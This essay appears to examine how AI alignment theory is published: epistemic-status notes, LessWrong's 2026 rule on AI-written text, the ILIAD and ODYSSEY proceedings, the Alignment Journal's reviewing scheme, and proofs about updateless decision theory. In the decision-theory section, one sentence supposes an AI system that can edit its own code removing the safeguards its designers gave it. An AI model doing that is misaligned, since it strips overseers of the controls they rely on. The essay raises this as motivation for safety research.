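Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians to label their unproved claims, and many authors on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum now do something similar. They open a post with an "Epistemic status" line, where they state how confident they are and often how much work went into the post. The line is optional, and authors can put whatever they like in it. But under a rule that LessWrong introduced in 2026, its software automatically rejects posts that appear to contain a lot of unlabelled AI-written text.

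### Where the notes came from

Epistemic-status notes began with a blogger called muflax, who marked the pages of a personal website with "epistemic states". In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explained wanting to keep old texts after a change of mind, though readers might take them for current opinions without a warning.

Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed adding a field for epistemic-status notes to LessWrong's posting form. In the comments, the user quanticle described how the custom had spread. muflax had used three main tags, "strongly believed", "partially believed" and "not believed", plus a few others such as "fiction" for pages that made no real claims. The essayist Gwern borrowed the idea but chose from a fixed list of words that US intelligence analysts use to express probability. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers on LessWrong, took it from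 Gwern and wrote the notes in free text, mostly as disclaimers on very speculative posts. Other people then copied Alexander. Issa Rice, whose post on agent foundations took so long to convert into a paper, also uses belief tags, credits Gwern for them, and confirms that Gwern got them from muflax.

Some notes on mathematical posts still serve muflax's original purpose, such as Turner's notice above the power-seeking post and Appel and Kosoy's warning about obsolete notation. A journal would have no obvious way to publish either one, because journals print corrections of mistakes and neither post was mistaken in that sense.

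Most notes, though, describe new work. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the EA Forum, suggests that authors state their expertise, the effort they put in and who gave them feedback. It matters to readers whether an author spent 30 minutes or 40 hours on a post. The explainer also recommends separate notes for different sections of a long post.

### What a mathematician would write instead

The notes in this table are invented. They show what a theorist might put above a post at three stages of the work, and how the same material would look in a mathematics paper.

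| State of the work | Forum note | Mathematics paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finished proof | "Confident. About 60 hours of work, and two friends checked the proof." | A theorem with its assumptions and a full proof. The friends appear in the acknowledgements. |
| Sketch | "Fairly sure this works, but I haven't proved the second lemma." | A theorem that begins "Suppose the following lemma holds", or a proof marked as a sketch. |
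| Speculation | "Shower thought. Maybe 30 per cent that this is true in general." | A conjecture or question at the end, with the cases already settled, or nothing at all. |

Mathematicians attach these labels to single statements, so one paper can contain two theorems and a conjecture without confusing anyone. A single note at the top of a post can't show which claims have which status. The mathematical version of the sketch, "If the lemma holds, the result follows", is also a complete theorem. Readers can check it without trusting the author, and anyone who later proves the lemma will also have proved the result.

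Mathematicians, however, rarely put a number on their doubts, and readers sometimes need one. When Wentworth and Lorell put the chance of a fatal flaw in much of their theory at over 80 per cent, anyone building on it could stop work the same day. A journal would not have published the warning until they knew what to correct.

But authors can only report the doubts they have, as Jeremy Gray pointed out about Jaffe and Quinn's labels. In August 2025, an honest epistemic-status note would have expressed confidence in the resampling theorem.

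### Do the notes help people publish?

Defenders of the notes mostly make a psychological argument. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel admits to first using them as a "hack" to publish half-baked ideas that were otherwise too uncomfortable to share. Zuegel still thinks the practice is honest and useful, and that it helps people write more.

Adam Zerner argued similarly in Raemon's thread that many people hesitate to post anything that isn't authoritative, and that a field with an option such as "exploratory" would make it clear that they can post tentative work. He also expected the prose to improve, because an author who has written "my best guess" at the top can leave out most of the later qualifications.

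Raemon gave the example of Sarah Constantin, a mathematician by training, who had written a post in a confident tone while being much less sure of its conclusions. Some readers complained. According to Raemon, Constantin found it harder to think while adjusting every sentence to sound modest enough. An epistemic-status note would have let Constantin argue forcefully and state the doubts separately.

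The argument could also apply to proofs, though none of these three people was talking about them. Someone who has proved a lemma but can't see how to finish has nothing to send to a journal, and may feel foolish posting the lemma without an explanation. Such fragments do appear on the forum. In January 2026, for instance, Gillen and Harwood posted their partial progress on natural latents under a title that began "Small Steps Towards Proving", which served the same purpose as a status note. The absence of referees probably did more than any labelling custom to make the post possible.

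### Jokes, excuses and misplaced trust

quanticle supported Raemon's proposal only on condition that authors had to choose from a fixed list. Left to themselves, they wrote things like "Casual", or used the space to show how witty they were. quanticle ignored the notes most of the time and had a friend who had filled an entire blog with ones that had nothing to do with knowledge. Raemon agreed that the jokes had become more common over the previous year.

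Raemon planned to let writers choose an epistemic status of "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative" and add an optional comment. Vladimir Nesov objected that fixed options lose nuance, like a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. quanticle replied that fixed options were worse for writers but better for readers, who could compare and filter posts. The three options would have suited mathematics poorly, since an author can be certain of a proof and have only a vague idea whether the theorem matters.

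Zerner thought readers could infer even from "Casual" that the author hadn't done much research and wasn't especially confident. Said Achmiz answered that only people who share the author's background can infer so much from one word. Achmiz had followed these writers since before LessWrong existed and still often couldn't tell whom they were addressing. A professor of algebra who arrives through a search engine has even less chance of understanding the label. "Theorem" and "conjecture" are much better labels for that reader, who has used them for decades.

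Gordon Seidoh Worley saw no need for the notes and thought that authors should deal with their uncertainty in the text. Finding words that expressed the right degree of confidence was part of how Worley worked out what to think. Constantin's experience was the opposite, and both accounts could be accurate. If so, a compulsory status field would help some authors and hinder others.

The journalist Ezra Klein raised a different worry on a podcast. When someone puts "60 per cent" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument, readers may decide that such a self-critical author must be right, rather than become more careful. Zuegel's experience fits this worry. Readers praised the notes a lot, which Zuegel found hilarious given why they were there.

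Notes could also excuse unfinished work, because a theorist who has posted a sketch and admitted that the last step is missing may feel less pressure to supply it. Gray had a similar fear about Jaffe and Quinn's proposal. The fear is plausible but still conjecture. The theorist might equally have kept the sketch private, and then nobody else could have finished it.

### How the forum looks from a university

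David Krueger, who urged safety researchers to publish at conferences, thinks LessWrong has endorsed arguments that are wrong because they depend on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". According to Transformer, Krueger wrote that established researchers see this and conclude that LessWrong's users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and feel very sure.

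A status note does little to address this complaint. An author who writes "70 per cent confident" still hasn't told readers what the argument assumes. Krueger mostly uses "rigour" to mean either formal definitions and proofs or experiments that are well described and well interpreted. A theorem meets the first standard because its statement includes its assumptions. Problems arose with the power-seeking theorems when people repeated them without those assumptions, and a confidence level would not have prevented that.

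Krueger's remark explains why mathematicians might not want their names on a site with that reputation, however carefully they label their own posts. For reasons unrelated to status notes, one alignment researcher has compromised by treating arXiv as the main place to publish and cross-posting to the forum. The researcher complained that forum readers reward posts attacking someone else's approach more than posts developing a new one, and compared the discussion to crabs in a bucket. The cross-posting was partly an attempt to set a better example.

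The problems themselves may also keep mathematicians away. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an academic mathematician who writes as alkjash, wrote that many problems in agent foundations are either badly defined or too hard to make progress on. A working mathematician replied that they had the same impression. Admitting uncertainty about a vague problem won't win over mathematicians who are put off by its vagueness.

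### How to measure the effect

All of this evidence is testimony from people who chose to comment, and none of it measures whether notes change what mathematicians write. Zerner suggested running Raemon's feature for a month to see whether users liked it, but that would not have shown whether it led people to post mathematics they would otherwise have kept private. Comparing existing posts with and without notes would be misleading, because authors are more likely to add a note when they are unsure.

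In a fair test, researchers would invite mathematicians with an unfinished result to post it. A random half would get a form with an epistemic-status field, and the rest would get the same form without it. The researchers would count how many people posted and, a year later, how many of the results had been proved.

Such a test would need about 290 mathematicians in each group if 20 per cent would post without the field and 30 per cent with it. That number would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The Alignment Forum probably has too few members, so most participants would have to come from university departments.

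The effect on readers would be easier to test. Researchers could give 60 mathematicians ten short arguments each, some containing a deliberate error, and randomly put a cautious note, a confident note or no note above each one. If the notes work as their defenders hope, the mathematicians should trust an argument less, and perhaps find more of its errors, when the note is cautious. If Klein's suspicion is right, a cautious note will make them trust the argument more.

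### A FAQ for mathematicians

In the comments on the same LessWrong post, alkjash reported persuading about 20 acquaintances, mostly through private conversation, that AI had a more than 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A commenter thought someone should make the case publicly in terms mathematicians would respond to, and that only another mathematician could. alkjash answered that writing for that audience felt costly and risky, and less effective than talking to people who already trusted the speaker.

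alkjash did it anyway. *AI safety: a short FAQ for mathematicians* (2026) answers four questions that a doubtful colleague might ask. One is whether AI research is just ugly linear algebra. alkjash replies that parts of alignment research are as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics, and gives agent foundations as an example, including the use of Löb's theorem to make programs cooperate. Language models can now handle the matrix multiplication, leaving people to choose good questions, and alkjash thinks nobody has better taste in questions than mathematicians.

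alkjash advises starting a reading course, contacting a local AI safety group or trying a fellowship of a few months, and expects that mathematicians will soon find it easier to get money for this work from donors than from the National Science Foundation. The last line acknowledges help from two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT 6 Astra.

LessWrong rejected the FAQ automatically. The only reason on the notice is that the site doesn't accept work that a language model has generated, co-written or edited. A moderator may not have read the arguments, so the rejection isn't evidence that the FAQ is wrong, badly written or unsuitable for mathematicians. The FAQ is still available on alkjash's website.

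### LessWrong's rule on AI-written text

LessWrong had a looser policy in 2025, at least for established users. They could use a model as a writing assistant if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. LessWrong suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post. Authors also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. LessWrong later admitted that this last condition amounted in practice to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else.

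The 2026 rule replaced this with a distinction based on how the text came about:

| Origin of the text | What the author must do |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it, even if a person edited it afterwards | Put it in a labelled block |
| A person wrote it and a model substantially revised it | Put it in a labelled block |
| A person wrote it and a model lightly edited it | Nothing |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | Nothing, unless the wording is the model's too |
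| Computer code | Nothing |

The label names the model. Authors can also put AI text in a collapsed section, which doesn't need a separate block if everything in it came from a model.

LessWrong's detection software now screens established users as well as newcomers, and the site said it would lower the score at which it refuses posts. This change affected alkjash, who had posted there before. First-time authors face a near-complete ban. A later version of the announcement has an exception for people who don't write fluent English. LessWrong tells them to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation.

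The rejection notice is worded more broadly than the rule, which permits light editing. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, put the boundary somewhere between suggesting changes to scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. It is unclear from the acknowledgement in the FAQ which of these the two models did. Habryka also said that authors who stand behind a heavily edited post can try to get round the software by messaging the moderators before publishing and asking for permission to leave out the blocks.

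### Why LessWrong wants to know who wrote a sentence

LessWrong took much of its reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay arguing that readers want contact with the mind behind the words, and that a language model's text has no mind behind it. For the moderators, it was enough that the named author hadn't produced the text, whether or not a model has a mind. If a reader asks why the author is confident of a statement, the author may have to admit that a model wrote it and that, on reflection, they aren't confident of it at all.

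An epistemic-status note such as "fairly sure" is useful only if the person who wrote it also settled on the claims in the post. A language model that edits the post can undermine the note without the author noticing, because models often add or remove qualifications when smoothing sentences. In a mathematical post, changing "for most agents" to "for agents" would turn a true statement into a false one.

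Neel Nanda, whose grokking post arXiv had turned down, was one of the critics. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, has a model turn it into prose and then edits the result. Nanda worried that several popular posts written with substantial help from a model would have needed labels that readers associate with rubbish. The moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as fully as if they had written it themselves. Habryka didn't trust people to judge this correctly and said that even users with high karma had been getting it wrong.

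Another user's experience supports Habryka. This user was dictating a long series and having Claude clean up the transcripts, and two-thirds of the way through saw no real difference in quality from ordinary writing. The user later reported in the same thread that the cleaned-up transcripts were "basically useless" to other readers and that almost every sentence had needed replacing by hand, but blamed the dictation more than Claude. This is only one case, but the series explained complicated ideas, as most alignment theory on the forum tries to do.

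### AI-written proofs

The testimony argument is weaker for mathematics than for opinion. Readers of a proof mainly want to know whether it is correct, and they can check that without knowing what the author believes. The rule partly reflects this by exempting code. A proof written in Lean is code, so an author could post a model-written one without a label. The same model's explanation of the proof in English would have to go in a block.

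That line is sensible because a computer can check the Lean version but not whether the English describes the same theorem, so readers need a person to take responsibility for the description. It works less well for an AI-written proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which isn't code but which people may skip if it appears in a block marked with a model's name. One user reported mostly skipping such blocks already.

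Before the change, one critic argued that good alignment research should be welcome however its author produced it, and that compulsory labels would drive it elsewhere. A moderator answered that models couldn't yet do useful alignment research on their own, and that a human expert could check and write up any exception. Lorell's proof about natural latents came a few months later, after a month of work with AI systems. It shows that the moderator's first claim may quickly go out of date for mathematics, although Lorell was the kind of human expert the moderator had in mind.

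The EA Forum, by contrast, no longer asks authors to disclose their use of AI, under the July 2026 version of its rule (Tremlett and Francis, 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy*). Instead, the site scans every post and labels it with how much AI writing it appears to contain. Tremlett and Francis expect nearly all fully AI-written text to be poor or off-topic, and they move such posts off the front page, but readers can still choose to see them. The FAQ would probably have appeared on the EA Forum with a label.

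Both systems use software to estimate how a text was written, and a wrong estimate harms the author more on LessWrong, where it can keep a post from appearing. Honest authors don't gain much from disclosure in either place. alkjash added an update to the top of the FAQ, reporting light use of language models for research and editing in all writing and a plan not to mention it in future unless it is obviously necessary. LessWrong's rule allows that, as long as the editing is light.

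## The Proceedings of ILIAD and the Alignment Journal

Careful labelling does not make a forum post count toward tenure. Since 2024, a group of alignment researchers has been trying to build a venue that universities recognise and that others in the field still want to read. They started with the proceedings of the ILIAD conference and are now launching a refereed journal, the Alignment Journal.

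*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, ignore earlier literature and reinvent existing work. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too impressed by credentials and unwilling to face the hardest problems. The organisers thought there was a lot of truth on both sides. Kosoy and Appel's update rule, which economists had published in 1993, fits the complaint about reinvention, and Critch's three-year wait for a journal fits the complaint about slowness.

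### Nine papers in more than eight months

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in Berkeley, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers published nine workshop papers in a trial proceedings, which took more than eight months. They called the delay "silly" and set a two-month limit for the next issue. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* took about eight months to publish Kosoy's 75-page article on bandits, so the new venue had so far been no faster than an established one.

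Reviewing caused much of the trouble. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the organisers assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers had no experience running such a process and had other priorities. They also found it hard to hold every paper to the same standard. They were happier with the quality of the papers and the number of submissions, which had been their main worry.

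Publication in the first issue is weak evidence that a proof is correct, because reviewers were assigned at random. A paper on decision theory could easily have gone to two reviewers who work on neural networks, and readers can't tell whether it did.

### Paid reviews at ODYSSEY

The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place in August 2025. For its proceedings, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment printed beside the author's abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at $300 each, the cost was about $850 per paper.

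The founders of the Alignment Journal later reported that the first reviews arrived promptly, but that reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The founders couldn't tell whether the promised payment or the conference deadline explained the early speed, and they hadn't paid anyone at that point. All the reviewers had the same offer, so the trial couldn't show whether payment improves reviews.

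ODYSSEY reviews papers, but its proceedings are non-archival, meaning that authors may publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards. However, an author who also wants to publish the work at COLT should first ask whether COLT would treat ODYSSEY as prior publication.

The reviewer abstract was the more original experiment. Several experts may spend days on a paper, but the public usually learns only that they accepted it. ALT solves this by publishing the reviews. The founders of the Alignment Journal think public reviewing makes people less honest and more defensive, and that a full transcript is tedious because it includes disagreements that the participants later settled. They prefer to keep the discussion private and have one reviewer write up what a reader would want to know.

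Reviewers were instructed to write 150 to 500 words on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. They had to describe weaknesses specifically instead of just calling something weak, and to avoid an overall verdict. Authors had to accept the text. The organisers expected arguments about it, but there were very few.

### Updateless decision theory

One of the ODYSSEY papers, Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, continues work that began on LessWrong 16 years earlier. In August 2009 Wei Dai posted a proposal there that became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

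A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows the difference this makes. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin lands heads.

Under most decision theories, the agent refuses, because paying now only loses money. But before the toss, a plan to pay had an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while a plan to refuse had an expected value of zero. An agent using UDT keeps to the better plan and pays.

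An ordinary agent that expected this puzzle would want to rewrite itself beforehand so that it would pay. An agent using UDT seems not to want this, since it will pay anyway. A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it never wants to replace it. This matters for AI safety because a system that can edit its own code might also remove the safeguards its designers gave it.

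Dai's original version chooses a response to one observation at a time:

UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a that maximises the expected payoff, given that "I respond to o with a".

The agent calculates this expectation with the probabilities it had before observing anything. The rule can go wrong when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to pressing red on the other turn, red is worth 5p and green is worth 10(1 − p). Red therefore looks better whenever p is above two-thirds, and the agent can end up with $5 instead of $10. In 2010 Dai corrected this with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, with one response for every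 possible observation.

### The first published proofs

*Understanding Trust*, a paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) for the first ILIAD conference, contains what is, to their knowledge, the first published theorem showing that UDT is reflectively consistent. Five of its 16 references are LessWrong posts, including three by Dai, so forum posts had already established priority for the ideas.

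The proof for UDT 1.1 takes only a few lines. It assumes that the decision problem is fair, meaning that the agent's payoff depends on what it does and not on how it thinks. Then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and earns the same payoff. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying. An agent that decides everything in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later decision, and nobody could build a powerful agent that worked this way. They wanted a theorem for UDT 1.0, in which the agent must trust choices it can't yet predict.

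They proved one, but it needs five assumptions. One assumption is that each self-modification changes exactly one response. Another is that the agent knows or overestimates the value of its future choice without knowing what the choice is. They compared this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They called their results "mathematical sketches".

In a note to funders, *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski called the ODYSSEY paper an incremental improvement. The earlier paper treated self-modification as a special class of action that always works, while the new one allows that any action might disrupt the agent's computation. Demski also lets the agent communicate with itself at other moments, which can remove the need for self-modification, roughly because an agent that can send its future self information has less reason to constrain that self's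 choices.

### What Daniel Herrmann told readers

From the title and acceptance alone, a hiring committee would learn that some reviewers had approved a paper on decision theory. Demski adds in the paper's abstract that the earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions and that this is a new attempt. The reviewer abstract, signed by reviewer Daniel Herrmann, would help a committee much more.

Herrmann thought the most important contribution might be a formal definition of a fair decision problem, which Demski's abstract doesn't mention. Agreeing on such a definition would make it easier for researchers to compare decision theories, because many existing tests assume an answer to the question in dispute. Herrmann also explained the two main theorems in words. Roughly, one is that in certain fair problems, an agent using UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself as long as it believes it will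 follow its own advice. The other gives conditions under which this belief is true.

Herrmann then listed the difficulties. The formalism is dense, and the theorems still need strong assumptions, including that agents can recognise other instances of themselves and coordinate with them. Demski designed the framework to prove results about UDT, so it is less useful for deciding between UDT and its rivals. Readers who hope for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", because the paper's achievement is to clarify concepts.

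A mathematics department would learn from this that the proofs are not the best evidence of Demski's technical ability. Philosophers who study rational choice would see that the paper concerns a general problem in their field, and an alignment organisation could decide whether to read it. Any of them could write to Herrmann for a fuller opinion, and a tenure committee could ask for an outside letter.

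The reviewer abstract can't replace an outside letter, which normally compares a candidate with others at the same stage. The instructions told Herrmann to avoid an overall assessment, and Herrmann didn't state how closely anyone had checked the proofs. A reviewer may also soften a criticism to avoid an argument, because authors have to accept the wording.

The founders published two other examples from ODYSSEY. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) identifies when very wide neural networks with random weights behave like random functions. The activation function that each unit applies to its input must be nonlinear and average zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it fails the second requirement unless one subtracts that amount from its output.

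The paper then conjectures that every network with a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network, such as never giving an all-negative output, has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly. Under the conjecture, 99 per cent of random networks have no such explanation.

An anonymous reviewer called the mathematical result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but a useful one. Committee members outside the field could hardly have judged that from the title. But the reviewer left out a limitation the authors mention in their conclusion, that making the outputs almost perfectly independent may take an exponentially wide network.

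Rif Saurous reviewed a theoretical model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow. Saurous warned that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper doesn't explain why general abilities appear so suddenly. The founders chose these three examples to show reviewer abstracts at their best, so other abstracts may be less informative.

### Who runs the Alignment Journal

The founders chose a journal rather than a conference because they wanted to publish papers all year and didn't want to organise an event. They also wanted people from neighbouring fields to review papers, whereas conferences tend to recruit reviewers from the people who submit.

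The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, who decide its policies and have the final say on papers. They include Vanessa Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Andrew Saxe of University College London. An action editor usually runs each paper's review under a senior editor's supervision. The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, handle operations and strategy.

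Seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, Jacob Tsimerman and the computer scientist Vince Conitzer, do not normally handle papers. One of them may serve as an ombudsman and hear complaints against editors. That could be useful in a small field, where editors will often know the authors personally. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year.

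The journal's board includes professors from well-known universities, which should make it look respectable to a committee unfamiliar with LessWrong. The founders also plan to meet the formal requirements of libraries and universities, including a serial number for the journal and a DOI for every article. Authors will pay no fees, and anyone will be able to read the articles.

### Archival status and the preprint rule

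Unlike ODYSSEY, the journal is archival, so authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. It accepts substantial extensions of conference and workshop papers, but adding proofs omitted from the conference version isn't enough. A learning theorist who wants a journal version of a COLT paper would therefore need new results, and just rewriting the paper for mathematicians would probably not qualify.

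Every submission must already be public under the author's name on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers. Reviewers can therefore find out who wrote a paper, which COLT tries to prevent. The rule could also have stopped authors from submitting computer science position papers, which arXiv now takes only after refereeing. The journal avoids this by exempting types of paper that the relevant server doesn't allow. It also accepts preprints posted on PhilPapers, a server for philosophy.

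### Correctness, insight and value

The editors will judge papers mainly on three criteria:

- *Correctness.* Proofs must be right and arguments sound. Authors must put serious caveats where readers will see them, for example in the abstract.
- *Insight.* The paper must improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems. It need not be new in the strict sense, so a good synthesis or translation between fields can qualify.
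- *Value.* For at least some alignment researchers, the paper must be the most valuable thing they could read now.

An editor applying the rule on caveats would have asked Turner and Tadepalli to put the missing symmetry condition in their abstract.

The value criterion is the biggest difference from other refereed venues. If the Alignment Journal accepts a theorem, readers can infer that its reviewers think alignment researchers should read it. A logic journal's acceptance of Critch's theorem wouldn't tell them that. Acceptance by the Alignment Journal would therefore both certify a paper and indicate its significance within the field, which authors have mostly had to seek in different places until now.

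The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Both a theorem and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" can qualify. The editors will normally reject, without sending them to reviewers, benchmark papers, surveys that lack deep synthesis, and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

The editors also want more negative results, including counterexamples and refutations of published work. Gillen and Harwood's counterexample to the resampling theorem is similar, though the editors would have to decide whether a forum proof counts as published work. If they accepted the counterexample, people who find mistakes in forum proofs could publish their findings in a journal.

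Under criteria like those at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, an article in the journal should count as refereed, but for the first few years it could count as "significant" only through its own citations.

### What a review would pay

The founders expect to pay reviewers about $500 to $2,000 per paper. As a starting point, they proposed $100 plus $20 per page, excluding appendices. An excellent review would earn double that. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

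| Review | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, standard quality, within three weeks | $100 + 20 × $20 + $100 | $600 |
| 20 pages, excellent, within two weeks, with the reviewer abstract | 2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + 2 × $100 + $300 | $1,500 |
| 13 pages plus a 70-page appendix, standard quality, at the deadline | $100 + 13 × $20 | $360 |

The first two rows are the founders' examples. The third applies their formula to a paper the length of Appel and Kosoy's COLT paper, where nearly all the proofs are in the appendices. If the appendix counted, the payment would be $1,760. Leaving it out gives reviewers the least reason to check the part of a theory paper where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. The founders have said they may adjust the page count for long appendices, and they should do so for mathematical papers.

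A careful check also takes a long time. Gillen and Harwood needed about 20 hours to find the resampling flaw. A reviewer who spent 20 hours on a 20-page paper would earn $50 an hour at the excellent rate and $25 at the standard one, before bonuses. Few experts would review a paper for that money alone, but it might persuade someone already interested in the paper to make time for it.

The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They think this is reasonable because a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5 to 6 per cent to that cost.

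They hope money won't be reviewers' only reward. Reviewers can sign the reviewer abstract and get public credit for understanding a paper well. But only accepted papers have reviewer abstracts, so a reviewer who finds a fatal error will get no public credit if the paper never appears.

### AI use by authors and reviewers

Under a tentative policy, the Alignment Journal lets authors, reviewers and editors use AI tools freely. They remain responsible for everything they write, and repeating a model's mistake is as serious as repeating a false claim from a colleague. Reviewers must tick a box, visible to everyone in the discussion, showing how they used AI. The policy doesn't require a similar statement from authors, but arXiv requires them to disclose significant use of AI in the preprint.

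This is almost the opposite of LessWrong's rule. The journal's editors want someone to take responsibility for the claims but don't mind who wrote the text, and that approach suits theorems better.

The journal is also likely to commission a report on each paper from an AI reviewing service, for about $30 per report. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impressions.

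The best evidence on such reports comes from AAAI, a large AI conference. According to the Alignment Journal, AAAI's organisers gave one AI review to each of 22,977 submissions for its 2026 meeting, for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. The biggest difference was in finding technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to +2.

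Respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly, and they also found the reviews long and fussy about small points. About 49 per cent of reviewers said the AI had missed something that people would catch, and only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, but the conference also tested the system on papers with deliberately inserted errors, and it found more of the errors than a single prompt to a model did.

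AI therefore seems more useful for the journal's first criterion than for the other two. Models have become much better at mathematics since that trial, so the editors may soon rely on them for much of the proof-checking. Reviewers could then spend more time judging whether a theorem's assumptions make sense and whether anyone in alignment needs it, as Wentworth did, unpaid, for the power-seeking paper.

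The founders also use language models to find reviewers. Conventional reviewer-matching software relies heavily on citations, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem under different names. A language model that linked "infra-Bayesianism" to work in imprecise probability could suggest a reviewer who knew the 1993 update rule.

### Invited papers and the October plan

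Riedel had expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. The journal announced its board after Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July. At that point it was only beginning to invite submissions from selected authors, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

It is unclear whether that happened on time, or whether the journal has published any papers. Few papers submitted in October could have appeared by early December, because reviewers have four weeks for their first report and Riedel did not expect to meet the one-month target at first. The journal plans to list papers under review on its homepage so that authors can see how busy it is before they submit.

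That list could discourage some authors. If a paper appears on it and is never published, others can guess that the editors rejected it or that the author withdrew it. Someone applying for a first job may not want to risk a visible rejection, though a professor can probably ignore one. The founders reply that several successful machine-learning conferences already make rejections public, and they report more favourable than unfavourable comments on the plan.

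### A journal without a reputation

The founders of the Alignment Journal acknowledge that researchers may hesitate to give good work to a new journal, especially an archival one. In their first announcement, they aimed to make taking part "credibly status-accruing", but warned that the project could fail and might even create another bottleneck for people chasing status. They promised to publish figures on speed, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the response was good. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes.

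The Alignment Journal's organizers plan to accept a fairly wide range of good papers and give awards to the best. They concede that most of the prestige would then depend on the editors' choice of winners, which is less transparent than ordinary acceptance. They also doubt that badges from a new journal will impress anyone, and expect signed reviewer abstracts to impress readers more.

None of this gives an untenured theorist much reason to choose the journal over COLT for a theorem that COLT would accept. The journal has more to offer for work like Demski's, which is too technical for most forum readers and doesn't fit a machine-learning conference. It may also attract people with secure jobs, who can help a new venue without hurting their careers, and their papers would build the journal's reputation, which younger authors need.

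### Money for reviewers

The founders themselves raised most of the objections to paying reviewers. Outsiders might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Editors might favour friends when deciding which reviews are excellent, and reviewers might argue about their ratings or suspect that editors prefer positive reports. The founders call the scheme an experiment and say they will change it or stop paying if it has bad effects.

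Some people can't accept payment, including many government employees and some foreign students. The journal will offer to donate their fee to charity, but the founders admit this is a weaker incentive.

A commenter asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund the journal to give their own evaluations more prestige. Riedel thought the money was not worth the risk of being biased or seeming biased, but might consider personal donations from the companies' employees. Riedel expected a successful journal to find plenty of other funders.

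### Philosophy and the fear of seeming soft

Another commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would publish very speculative philosophy. Riedel replied that a new technical journal takes a risk by including fields with less objective standards, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". Separate sections for mathematical and philosophical papers might help, but Riedel thought they would be hard to manage before the journal was established.

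Riedel also said there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of the philosophy it should publish. The commenter suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT.

The journal's published scope is a compromise that includes decision theory and moral philosophy, provided the argument is precise enough to be shown wrong. Demski's paper would probably meet that standard. Dai's original post, on which Demski's theorems depend, might not have met it, so similarly speculative ideas will probably continue to appear first on forums.

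### Paying for reviews on the Alignment Forum instead

When researchers discussed an earlier proposal for an alignment journal, one critic wanted to concentrate on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the readers already were. The critic worried that a separate journal would divide researchers' attention, and suggested paying people to review posts and turning the Forum itself into a kind of journal. A supporter of the proposal sympathised with that worry but didn't think a new venue would be very hard to create.

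The founders of the Alignment Journal address the worry partly through the journal's design. Researchers can volunteer to review any paper on the public list, much as forum readers comment on whatever interests them, but an editor decides which volunteers to accept. The preprint rule lets anyone read and discuss a paper on a forum long before the journal publishes it.

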